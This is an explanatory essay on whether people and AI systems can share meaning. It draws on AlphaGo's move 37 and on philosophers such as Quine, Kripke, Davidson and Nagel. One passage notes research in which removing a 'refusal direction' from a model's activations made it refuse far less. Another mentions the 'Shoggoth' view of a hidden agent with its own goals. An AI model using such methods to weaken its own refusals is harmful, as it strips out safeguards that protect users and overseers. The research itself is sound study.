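# Can humans and advanced AI systems share meaning when their solutions to tasks differ fundamentally?

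## What it would take for a person and a machine to share meaning

Two parties share meaning, in the everyday sense, when they use signs to stand for the same things and would apply those signs to new cases in the same way. Similar bodies, similar senses and a language learned from one another help people do this. An artificial intelligence (AI) system has much less of this in common with people. It can solve a task using features that people do not notice or have no words for, so someone who takes its advice or has to check its work may wonder whether the two of them mean the same thing. The question involves the philosophy of language, linguistics and the study of how neural networks work internally.

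### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that the company Google DeepMind had built to play Go, won a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. In Go two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The corners and edges are the easiest places to do it. Players count lines inward from the edge, and Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, repeat the proverb that goes with them: the third line brings territory, the fourth line brings influence, meaning the effect of a stone on the area around it. (Fan Hui is the professional whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in 2015.)

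In the second game, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line of the right side. AlphaGo answered with move 37, a black stone at P10, on the fifth line and one step diagonally towards the centre from Lee's stone. Players call this a shoulder hit, and it is an ordinary way to press an opponent down towards the edge. But as one participant noted in the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*, the stone was farther from the edge than is normal for this shape. It seemed to let White firm up the whole right side, which players would ordinarily consider an advantage for White.

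Ken Regan, a computer scientist who was watching the broadcast, reported in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) that the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, took the move for a transmission error. Redmond thought P7 was more normal because a stone there would have supported Black's group at the lower right. According to a draft of the same piece, Regan first thought that a beginner might play P10. Lee left his chair and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. According to a statement on Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated that figure itself, so it played the move despite estimating that a human was very unlikely to do so.

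The professionals had good reason to misread move 37. Their rules of thumb summarise a very large number of games between people, in which a move that breaks such a rule is usually a mistake. Spectators also tend to count the margin, whereas AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a near-certain win by a point and a half over a likely win by twenty. That probably explains some slack-looking moves late in the same game, but nobody has shown that it explains move 37.

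People found plenty to say about the shoulder hit afterwards. Regan noted that the stone had influence towards the centre and the north, that Lee felt obliged to defend the north, and that White later had to fall back two rows on the right side. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, tied the shoulder hit to Black's move 15, a kind of move that players usually hold back until much later in the game. AlphaGo added a supporting stone at move 29, the shoulder hit then made the whole plan work, and Black ended up with ten points there. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), another Go program, KataGo, analysed the game and chose the same move, after one preliminary exchange.

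Accounts differ on how much the move mattered. Google DeepMind calls it pivotal and says it helped AlphaGo win the game. Regan relays expert commentary that Lee was ahead for several stretches after the move, but Lee said he never felt that he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Regan also reasonably asked who besides AlphaGo could now check the human commentators.

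Most of these explanations describe what the stone did in one game, so they would not tell a player when to try another fifth-line shoulder hit. Redmond came closer in 2017, when he told the American Go E-Journal that a later version of AlphaGo often used shoulder hits to dominate the centre early on, but that only loosely describes a habit. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that AlphaGo had picked up some general pattern in the board state, and write that the concept behind the move is not yet understood.

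### Four things two parties can share

"Did they understand each other?" is too coarse a question for a case like this, so it helps to split it into four questions, each with its own test.

| Term | What it requires | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared success | Two parties complete a task together, whatever each takes the signals to mean | Look at the outcome |
| Shared reference | Two parties use a sign to pick out the same things | See what each picks out |
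| Shared concept | Two parties sort new and unusual cases the same way under a sign | Give both parties cases that neither has met |
| Shared rationale | A person can follow why the machine's solution works, well enough to apply the reason to new cases | Have the person solve a fresh case from the reason alone |

Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. He and the program completed the task together, but his job did not require him to see the point of the move at P10, and hardly required him to know about Go. If someone in another room had instead received a number between 1 and 361, pressed the button with that number, and never learned that a robot arm was placing a stone, the game would have gone the same way. That person and AlphaGo would have succeeded together without any shared reference.

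Redmond at first doubted the reference, suspecting that the sign on his screen did not match the point AlphaGo had chosen. Once he accepted that it did, he and AlphaGo were referring to the same point, but they differed in how they judged the move. Until move 36, an observer could have supposed that the two sorted moves into good and bad in much the same way. Many different ways of sorting moves agree on ordinary positions, and it took an unusual position to reveal the difference. This is why the definition of a shared concept includes new and unusual cases.

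A person could also acquire the concept without knowing the rationale. A student who drilled on thousands of AlphaGo's games might learn to predict its shoulder hits by feel, even in odd positions. Baker and Fan report that the Korean professional Kim Jiseok won with an AlphaGo variation in a notoriously complicated corner sequence. We cannot tell from the win whether he was copying the variation or understood why it works.

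Another of AlphaGo's novelties does come with a reason that people can use. Players had long disparaged an early invasion of the corner at the "3-3 point" because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the textbook exchanges. This makes the corner a little less secure, but the invader gains territory while giving up only moderate influence, and players can apply the same trade-off in a new corner. They can do so without knowing whether anything inside the program corresponds to "leave out the exchanges". Shared rationale here concerns why the solution works rather than what the machine computed to reach it, so a true explanation of a move can be a poor description of the program that made it.

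### Two things that go by the name of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for two different achievements, and it is easy to take evidence of one for evidence of the other.

Symbol grounding is the connection that makes a sign stand for something in the world rather than only for other signs. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the problem in 1990 by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more entries. In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan also used the term "grounding" for the process by which the parties to a conversation build common ground, which is what they take each other to know and accept. One person says something, the other shows that they have followed or asks for clarification, and the two move on once the understanding is good enough for their purpose.

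*Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens* (Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) identifies a related split within AI research. In static grounding, a system links a query to a fixed store of knowledge that both sides assume they share. In dynamic grounding, each side asks for clarification and provides it. The paper's example is a drone that surveys an area with a human operator. The drone relies on stored knowledge for the purpose of the mission and asks the operator about any object it cannot identify. Bajaj and colleagues complain that without an agreed definition of grounding, nobody can tell a real advance from an adjustment to one task. Static grounding falls short of what Harnad wanted, because linking a word to a database entry does not explain what connects the entry to the world.

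Symbol grounding and the ability to clear up misunderstandings do not always occur together in practice. AlphaGo's "P10" referred to a definite point on a board that Lee could see and had to respond to, but Lee could not ask what the stone was for, and the program could not detect that he was puzzled. A chatbot can rephrase, take a correction and ask what the user meant, but philosophers dispute whether its words connect to anything beyond other words. A fluent exchange is therefore weak evidence of symbol grounding, and grounding alone does not let two parties discover that they have misunderstood each other.

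### Ways in which an AI can be alien

Writers on AI use the word "alien" to mean several things. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) classifies these meanings.

Writers who discuss whether AI is "alien" may mean its capabilities, its goals or the ideas it produces. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it comes from a process unlike biological cognition and surpasses people on some dimensions while being merely different on others. On goals, Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that training on text teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits can be described in roughly human terms. They contrast this with the "Shoggoth" view, in which an underlying agent with its own goals is only playing the Assistant. Artiles and colleagues use "alien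 space of science" for research directions that are coherent but that existing communities of scientists were unlikely to come up with. Once someone has stated such an idea, scientists can understand and test it like any other.

Differences in goals or ability don't prevent shared meaning. A thief and a banker want different things but mean the same thing by "money"; otherwise they couldn't be rivals over it. A Go player far stronger than Lee Sedol can still agree with him about which stones are on the board.

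Pierucci and colleagues consider a stronger possibility, that a language model represents and uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers might locate such a distinction inside the model, measure when it is active and record what happens when they alter it, and still be unable to say what it distinguishes. They would agree on which pattern they were discussing, but it would be doubtful that they shared its meaning with the model. This possibility overlaps with that of alien goals, since Marks and colleagues allow that the goals of a Shoggoth might be "inscrutable", and a goal that nobody could put into human terms would be an example of both.

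Lacking a word is a much smaller problem than lacking a concept. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers can use one word for both and still see the difference. It also matters whether people can learn a concept they lack. Hewitt and colleagues describe human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping areas, and they call some machine concepts "alien" even though people can learn them, as some chess grandmasters have done from the program AlphaZero. The term "alien concept" is more useful for a distinction that a machine uses but people cannot adequately translate into concepts they have or can learn. Theorists have argued that undescribable distinctions must exist in principle, but Pierucci and colleagues themselves say it is an open empirical question whether trained models use any.

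Move 37 was at least an idea that people were unlikely to have but could appreciate once they saw it. The record of the game cannot settle whether there were also reasons behind the move that no person could find, because those would look the same as reasons that nobody has found yet.

### Where a machine's distinctions come from

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the positions of the stones on a Go board or codes for the words of a sentence. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, puts each sum through a simple function and passes the new list to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. The last list is the output, such as a probability for each possible move or next word. In training, a procedure compares the output with a target, works out how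 a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions, the weights encode whatever distinctions help reduce the error, without an engineer writing in a rule about, for example, shoulder hits.

An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point while it processes an input. A representation is an internal pattern that tracks something and that the system uses in its computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite work on both parts of this definition. Hewitt and Manning could recover the grammatical tree of a sentence from a language model's activations, which shows that the activations track grammar but not that the model uses this information. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations, a fixed pattern of raised and lowered numbers, that goes with refusing a request. The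 model refused much less when they removed this direction and more when they added it, which is evidence that the model uses it.

Representations are hard to read because they seldom sit in one place. A pattern spread over many numbers can encode a single concept, and Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that such patterns can overlap, so a network can hold more features than it has numbers to encode them. DeepMind could in principle have printed every activation behind move 37 and still not known why AlphaGo played it. Fan Hui and two other professionals later reviewed the match using the program's real-time assessments, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016), but a figure for who is ahead doesn't explain why the program chose a move.

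A network's training target strongly affects which distinctions it learns. The AlphaGo of 2016 first learned to imitate strong human players, using about 30 million moves from 160,000 games. It then played against copies of itself, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. Self-play rewards a distinction only if it helps to win, whether or not people make the same distinction. Where the machine's distinctions do match people's, it is because the game makes them useful to both. For example, both need to know whether a group of stones can survive. After losing to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, told reporters that the previous year's version had played much like a human and that the new one played like a god of Go (Fortune, 2017). One beaten player's impression is weak evidence, but it is consistent with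 what one would expect.

Unlike a system trained by self-play, a language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. The distinctions people draw affect what they write, so a model that tracks those distinctions predicts better, and training therefore moves it towards human concepts. But a model can also use regularities in text that no reader has noticed, and a concept that closely matches a human one may still differ from it. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single "sentiment neuron", whose activation rose and fell with how positive a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give its concept a new name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has yet worked out. Developers also go on to train language models by rewarding results, which restores some of the freedom that self-play gives a system to depart from human concepts.

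Hewitt and colleagues argue that larger models will not close the gap without further help. People and machines seem to have come to share more concepts as models improved, but they argue that models may well have grown more like people only while catching up with them. Once a machine surpasses human ability, it does things people do not yet know how to do, so they expect the gap to widen. The argument is more convincing for Go than for language, because winning can show that a Go program has improved without any human judgement, whereas a model that only predicts what people write gets better by matching them more closely.

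## Philosophical arguments about interpreting a very different speaker

Someone who wants to know what a machine means by its signs may have no dictionary or shared upbringing to rely on. Philosophers have studied this problem since 1960, mostly for human strangers. They call it radical interpretation, which means working out a speaker's meanings and beliefs from behaviour and circumstances alone. They disagree about how much such evidence can establish and whether a speaker could be too different to interpret.

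### What "gavagai" refers to

The American philosopher W. V. Quine posed the problem in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a linguist who has no interpreter for a language no outsider has studied. A rabbit runs past, a man says "Gavagai", and she writes "Rabbit" as a first guess. She can't test the guess only by waiting for more remarks. If the language has separate words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit", the man will volunteer only one at a time, and she won't learn that he would have accepted all three. So she has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and see whether he agrees.

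She even has to guess which replies count as agreement. Suppose she keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok". She can repeat the man's own statements back to him, and if he usually answers "Evet", it probably means "yes".

Quine thought this would take her quite far. If the man agrees to "Gavagai?" whenever an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?", she can match the two as whole sentences. She can also find the word for "not", since it turns a short sentence he accepts into one he rejects. She might be wrong about any of this, but only in the way any scientist who generalises from a sample might be.

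The difficulty comes when she asks what the word "gavagai" applies to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage of a rabbit's life. A man whose word applied to rabbit stages would agree to "Gavagai?" on exactly the same occasions as one whose word applied to rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at a part of it and a stage of it.

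The linguist could ask the man whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to translate "are the same". Suppose he accepts a certain phrase when she points to one rabbit in the morning and again in the evening. If she translates the phrase as "are the same", gavagais are rabbits, since the same rabbit was there both times. If she translates it as "are stages of the same animal", gavagais are rabbit stages. The man would give the same answers either way. Quine argued that two linguists could keep adjusting their translations like this until each had a manual that fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, even though the two manuals gave incompatible translations of countless sentences. In his view neither linguist would be wrong, because there would be no further fact about which manual was correct.

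Quine's claim that incompatible translations can fit the same evidence is easier to believe about one word than about a whole language. Quine admitted that he had no pair of rival translation manuals, since making one would mean translating an entire language twice. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, lists counterexamples from Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor, and repairs that Crispin Wright and others have suggested. One possible problem arises when words are combined. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot runs past. It has a white part, so if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part", a speaker ought to accept "white gavagai", and presumably would not. A defender of this translation could render "white" as "part of a white animal", but would then have to explain why speakers also use the word for clouds.

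The claim that there is no fact about which translation is right also depends on what counts as evidence. Quine counted only what speakers are disposed to say and do. He granted that a bilingual's translations might correspond to something in the bilingual's nerves, but replied that the nerves of another equally fluent bilingual could match a rival translation manual. A philosopher who thinks that a word's causes or its role in a speaker's thinking help to fix its meaning need not accept Quine's conclusion.

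If Quine is right, shared reference is never quite secure, though the linguist and the man could still catch rabbits together. Quine later accepted that the same doubt arises between two speakers of English, so indeterminacy by itself gives no special reason to doubt that people can share meaning with a machine.

### Groupings that seem obvious

In practice the linguist would immediately choose "rabbit". Quine noted that she would be assuming the man is enough like her to have a short word for a whole animal and no short word for its stages. He accepted this as a working rule, but not as a law about how people speak. The assumption is much safer for another human than for a speaker with a different body and history.

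In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected such assumptions with our "innate flair" for sorting things into kinds. In his example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some prior sense of what resembles what, the animal could never form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally like and unlike the old one.

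Quine thought that natural selection had probably produced this sense of similarity, insofar as it helps us predict events. He added, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that people's groupings change as they grow up and that scientific theory eventually supplies different standards. For example, a child may group whales with fish, while a zoologist groups them with mammals.

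There is some reason to expect a very different learner to group things partly as we do. If a grouping helps people because it follows a regularity in nature, it may also help a machine that has to predict the same things. There is less reason to expect agreement where our groupings reflect what human eyes can see or human bodies need. Researchers can test how far human and machine groupings overlap by comparing the similarity judgements of people and machines.

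### Going on in the same way

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show how much depends on these groupings. With the start of 2030 as the cut-off, an object is grue if it is green and examined before then, or blue and not examined before then. An object does not have to change colour to be grue.

Suppose a jeweller has examined a thousand emeralds before 2030 and found them all green. They were also all grue, meaning green if first examined before 2030 and blue otherwise. She will expect the next emerald, which she will first examine in 2030, to be green if she generalises that all emeralds are green, but blue if she generalises that all emeralds are grue. The thousand stones fit both generalisations equally well.

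Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date. He thought we may rely on "green" because people have a long record of making predictions with it. Goodman (1984) held that valid induction requires "right categorization" and that a way of sorting things is neither true nor false. A speaker with a different record could therefore sort things differently without being mistaken about any fact.

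Saul Kripke applied a similar doubt to meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and 5 otherwise. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57.

| Problem | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 + 30 | 42 | 42 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
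| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

She answers 125 to the last problem. In Verheggen's account of the case, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a sceptic then asks what makes her so sure that she used to mean plus. Her past answers fit both functions. She never told herself what to do with 68 and 57 in particular, and Sider's teaching notes, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quote Kripke's reason why this matters, which is that she had only ever given herself a finite number of examples. If she says that she learned to count two heaps together, the sceptic asks what she meant by "count". If she appeals to her dispositions, Kripke replies that these include dispositions to make mistakes, and that she has none for numbers too long to read in a lifetime. Her dispositions show what she will answer, but the question was what she ought to answer to keep to her meaning.

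Kripke described the problem as a new form of scepticism, though *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* points out that he also compared it with Quine's and Goodman's arguments. Unlike Quine, he let the sceptic draw on everything in the woman's memory and thoughts. In *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, Wright (1984) answered that an intention can be general from the start and that people ordinarily know their own intentions without inferring them. That may reassure the woman, but it doesn't help someone else who has only her answers to go on.

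Nobody seriously suspects a neighbour of meaning quus by "plus". The doubt can be practical for a system that has learned from examples, because its answers beyond the range of those examples may differ from what people expect. Even a long record of agreement therefore does not guarantee a shared concept.

### Forms of life and the talking lion

Kripke took his problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that Kripke presented it only as the argument that had struck him. In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil learns to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and does well up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and when his teacher objects, he insists that he has gone on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him with someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip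 towards the wrist.

A further rule won't correct this pupil, since he could misapply that one too. Wittgenstein responded that following a rule is a practice. People react to training in much the same way and agree in most of their judgements, which he called agreement in "form of life". Without that background, there would be no standard for going on correctly. In Kripke's community-centred account, we say that someone means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough, and it makes no sense to say this of a person considered in complete isolation. On that view, we could say that a machine means plus if it took part in our practice reliably enough, whatever happened inside it. But we would still be relying on a finite run of answers, so the next one could surprise us.

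Much later in the book, Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. The University of Oxford's *DPhil the Future*, a post by a doctoral student, gives the usual explanation, that meaning arises from shared forms of life. But just before the remark, Wittgenstein writes that a traveller in a country with strange traditions may master the language and still be unable to make sense of the people. Likewise, we may be able to translate the lion's sentences but fail to see why it would say them. That is closer to a lack of shared rationale than to a lack of shared reference.

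Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion is probably too strong as a claim about actual lions. Lions get hungry, chase antelope and defend their cubs, so we could understand a good deal of what one said. The remark is more worrying when applied to a speaker without a body or anything like an animal's needs.

The same student describes a stranger possibility, in which the rules for reading a message change as part of the message. If a sender transmitted "I like like", the repetition might prompt the receiver to complete the thought using a model that both keep updating. The two could have a coherent conversation that an outsider took for noise. Quine's linguist would struggle, because she needs "gavagai" to keep its meaning while she tests her guess. The student offers no evidence that current AI systems communicate this way, and mentions simulations in which AI agents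 tend to settle on stable conventions.

### Charity and a common cause

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, took up Quine's problem and asked how an interpreter can begin. An interpreter can't tell what a speaker believes without understanding the speaker's words, which in turn requires knowing a good deal about what the speaker believes. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) proposes starting from the sentences the speaker holds true, because an interpreter can notice that a speaker accepts a sentence before knowing what it means.

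His example uses two kinds of sailing boat, the ketch and the yawl, which differ in the position of the small rear mast. A ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Your friend may have misjudged the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely using "yawl" a little differently from you. You then reinterpret the word to keep a sensible account of what he believes.

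Davidson thought that all interpretation starts by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. The interpreter then matches each sentence with circumstances that the interpreter believes hold when the speaker accepts it. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson regarded it as a condition of understanding anyone, because nothing can count as a mistake until the interpreter has matched many sentences. He allowed for errors that the interpreter can explain.

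Charity works badly when the speaker knows more than the interpreter, because the standard is what the interpreter believes. When Michael Redmond took move 37 for a transmission error, he was doubting the sign so as to avoid attributing a terrible move to a strong player, much as one reinterprets "yawl". Once that reading was ruled out, his own judgement of good moves told him that AlphaGo had blundered. What allowed people to reconsider was that they knew the program was trying to win and could see how the game went. So an interpreter should sometimes revise their own opinions instead of the translation, but needs to know what the speaker is trying to do before they can tell when. (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object to using radical interpretation on AI systems in the first place.)

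Davidson later used what he called triangulation to explain how words come to be about things in the world. When a child says "table", the cause could be the table, the light from it or a pattern on the child's retina. An adult watching also sees the table, and notices that the child responds similarly to things the adult finds similar. The causes of the child's response and the adult's response meet at the table, so the word is about the table. Quine had matched stimulations instead of objects, because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt "Gavagai". His approach works poorly for two speakers with different senses, who may never receive the same stimulation, whereas Davidson's requires only that they respond to the same object.

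The adult and child must, however, group their surroundings in overlapping ways. If the child's responses followed something the adult could not detect, the adult would find no pattern in them. Triangulation also doesn't settle Quine's problem, because a rabbit and its parts are in the same place, so the lines from the adult and the child meet at both. It supports a looser kind of shared reference, which is usually enough for two speakers to point something out to each other.

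### Total and partial failure of translation

The best-known part of Davidson's 1974 paper concerns languages we could not translate. He distinguishes total failure, in which we could translate no significant range of sentences, from partial failure, in which we could translate some but not others.

The quickest argument against a total failure of interpretation is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity would also be evidence that it was not speech. Davidson believed this conclusion but thought it unsatisfactory merely to assert it. He began from the connection between speech and thought. A speaker needs finely distinguished beliefs and intentions to assert something, and it seems unlikely that we could attribute those to anyone whose words we could not translate.

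Davidson considers whether a chain of translators could connect us to a language we cannot translate ourselves. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood their word for "translating".

Davidson next considers what would make an untranslatable system of signs a conceptual scheme, a set of concepts for describing the world. One possibility is that it organises reality or experience in its own way. But we can only organise something that has parts, as we organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts. If we describe the parts in familiar terms, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, a language that organises them must be much like ours. Another possibility is that the scheme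 fits all the evidence there could ever be. Davidson argues that fitting all possible evidence amounts to being true, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of this statement translates the German sentence. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation, so we cannot make sense of a language whose sentences are largely true but wholly untranslatable.

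This last step is open to doubt. An English speaker may reasonably believe that most of a Finnish physics textbook is true without being able to translate a line of it. Davidson could reply that somebody else can translate it, but he would still need to explain why a sentence must be translatable by beings like us to be true. Tarski's test for a theory of truth does not obviously provide a reason.

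We can also have grounds for calling something a language before we can read it. Archaeologists treat Linear A, an undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete, as writing because they know people made the tablets, and the layout and numerals suggest records of goods. Davidson's point may survive this example, because it concerns languages that nobody could translate, and archaeologists assume that Linear A could be translated. His argument is therefore more convincing about when we have grounds to call something a language than about what languages could exist. If nobody could interpret a machine's signals, we would have little reason to call them a language, but they might still do something complicated and important.

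Partial failure of translation is far more relevant than total failure to the gap between people and machines, since we can clearly describe much of what a Go program does. Davidson grants that one language may have a simple word with no equivalent in another, not even a longer phrase. We can recognise such a gap because the two languages have enough in common elsewhere. His argument therefore allows for individual alien concepts, which we could locate by their relation to concepts we share.

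Davidson denies that such gaps could ever show that someone has radically different concepts. When a stranger rejects a sentence that we accept, we can say that they disagree with us or that they mean something else by it, and he thinks no general principle forces us to choose one explanation over the other. He also refuses to conclude that everyone shares a single scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes differing, we can't make sense of their being the same. *In defence of a Dogma (2004)* uses Davidson's own work to construct counterexamples, and concludes that Davidson equivocates in moving from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative conceptual schemes".

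Davidson is probably right that a single disagreement doesn't reveal whether two speakers have different concepts or different opinions, but in practice a pattern of disagreements can. If a friend calls every ketch he sees a "yawl" and can describe the position of the mast correctly, we have good reason to think he uses the word differently. If he corrects himself when the boat comes closer, he had made a mistake. Going through unusual cases is the natural way to distinguish the two, even if it never gives a proof.

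### Things we may be unable to conceive

Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things we could never conceive of, even after learning more with minds about as good as ours. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the dispute. Nagel regarded the opposite view as a form of idealism, since it makes reality depend on our capacity for thought, and he named Davidson as someone who held it.

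According to Nagel, his opponents argue that general ideas such as "exists" and "true" apply only to the kinds of things our more specific ideas cover. If so, we can't make sense of something that exists but lies beyond every specific concept we could have. Nagel replies by asking us to imagine people whose mental age stays at nine. We understand some truths that they never will, and other beings might be in the same position relative to us.

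Edward finds this unconvincing as it stands, because the comparison explains why Nagel's view is the natural one but does not address what its opponents believe are strong reasons for rejecting it. He likens this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. That seems a fair complaint, but Nagel's example has more force against Davidson because it describes only a partial failure of translation. The permanent nine-year-olds could talk to us about rabbits and the weather, so we would have ordinary grounds for calling each other speakers. Davidson's argument against a wholly untranslatable language does not apply to such a case.

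Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The adults explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow. Suppose the child will never be able to follow mates this difficult. The child still has all the concepts needed, because the adults can give the whole explanation in terms of kings, moves and captures. So even if every truth can be stated in our language, as Davidson held, there may be truths that we cannot understand. Edward uses this point to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism.

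The example also shows that people and a machine could share all the relevant concepts without sharing a rationale. A Go program's reason for a move might be a very long series of ordinary facts about which stones get captured. Better translation would not help a person who could not hold the series in mind.

### What an interpreter needs

To begin, an interpreter must share an environment with the speaker, and both must be able to respond to the same parts of it. People with similar senses can largely take this for granted. But a machine that receives an image as a list of numbers may respond to a detail of the image while a person responds to the animal in it. The two could then apply the same words to every picture they had looked at together, even though their words referred to different things.

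To generalize beyond the cases already tested, the interpreter also needs a sense of similarity that overlaps at least partly with the speaker's. The linguist could learn a great deal from a man who grouped rabbits with hares, provided they eventually saw a hare together. An interpreter who looks only at typical cases will overestimate how much they share with the speaker.

Environment and similarity are still not enough for an interpreter to decide how to treat a statement that looks wrong. The interpreter also needs some idea of what the speaker is trying to do. People knew that AlphaGo's aim was to win at Go. If they had not known this, they could not have told whether a stone on the fifth line was a blunder, a good move or a move in some other game.

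## Philosophical arguments about what an AI system's outputs mean

Quine's linguist could assume that the man who said "Gavagai" meant something, but whether a machine means anything by its words is disputed. If a chatbot's sentences represent nothing, its users have no meaning to share with it, however useful the sentences are. If the sentences do represent something, their content may still differ from what the same words mean in English.

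### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument against meaning in language models is a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020) in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

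The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in response to similar-looking messages. A is satisfied because she assumes that a person is answering and reads a meaning into the words. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help.

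Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation that pairs each expression with the intentions a speaker can use it to convey, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions, so listening for longer would not help it understand. They make the same point about Java. Nobody would expect a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub to be able to run a program if it had never seen what any program did.

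Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that a learner could pick up some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code paired with tests that specify the program's correct output. Developers now train many chatbots on images and reward them for code that works, so the argument covers fewer systems than it did in 2020.

Bender and Koller's octopus can neither tell the islander A how to fight off a bear with sticks nor pick out a stick from a set of objects. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do much better, but that wouldn't refute their argument, since people have written plenty of advice about bears. An octopus that had read all of it might save A's life and still be unable to pick out a stick, so the two would succeed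 at the task without sharing reference.

### Meaning from relations between concepts

Researchers disagree about whether text alone can give a model some real understanding of language. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, roughly half said that it could, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

One reply to the octopus argument is that meaning depends less on reference than Bender and Koller assume. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, give the example of postage stamps. We would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very large packages, even if we had never considered such stamps before. We could do so because we know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning largely from its role among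 other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Text carries traces of these roles because people with the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

If they are right, a person and a language model could share much of a concept while sharing little of its reference. For example, the two might give the same answer about whether a glass stamp is a stamp, even though only the person could find a stamp in a drawer.

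Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that a pattern of relations can fit more than one subject. A statement of the form "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. An electronic component called an AND-gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, but the voltages don't refer to truth. The objection resembles Quine's problem, in which a speaker's use of a word around rabbits fits more than one translation.

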